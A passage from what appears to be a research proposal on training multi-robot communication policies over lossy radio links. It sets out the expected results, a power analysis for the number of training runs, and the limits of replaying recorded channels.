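The main results would be the share of the messages' benefit that each team keeps and the gap between that team and one trained on the same channel. If policies trained on a perfect link and given a predictor came within a few points of the matched teams on most channels, engineers could add a predictor at the receiver instead of retraining. If those policies fell far behind in corridor but not in SpreadXY-4, the need for retraining would depend on how closely agents have to coordinate. If the standard code did as well as the learned signals, the added difficulty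 of learning over a noisy link would be hard to justify.

The trial would need more training runs than any study in the table of error figures. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a true difference of 10 points with a probability of 80% takes about 16 runs per method. With four runs, the difference would have to be about 20 points. Testing each run in 200 episodes would keep the error from sampling episodes below four points. Training policies under six conditions (no messages, perfect links, random loss and each of three selected test channels) on three tasks would take 6 × 3 × 16 = 288 runs, not counting the teams for the other approaches. The predictors would add less, since Herald needs only 480 recorded battles per team.

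Replaying a recorded link reproduces only the losses that occurred on the paths the robots took during the recording. A team with a different policy would take other paths, send at other times and lose other messages. The most successful teams would also have to run on physical robots, with the same routes blocked and the same background radio traffic for each team.
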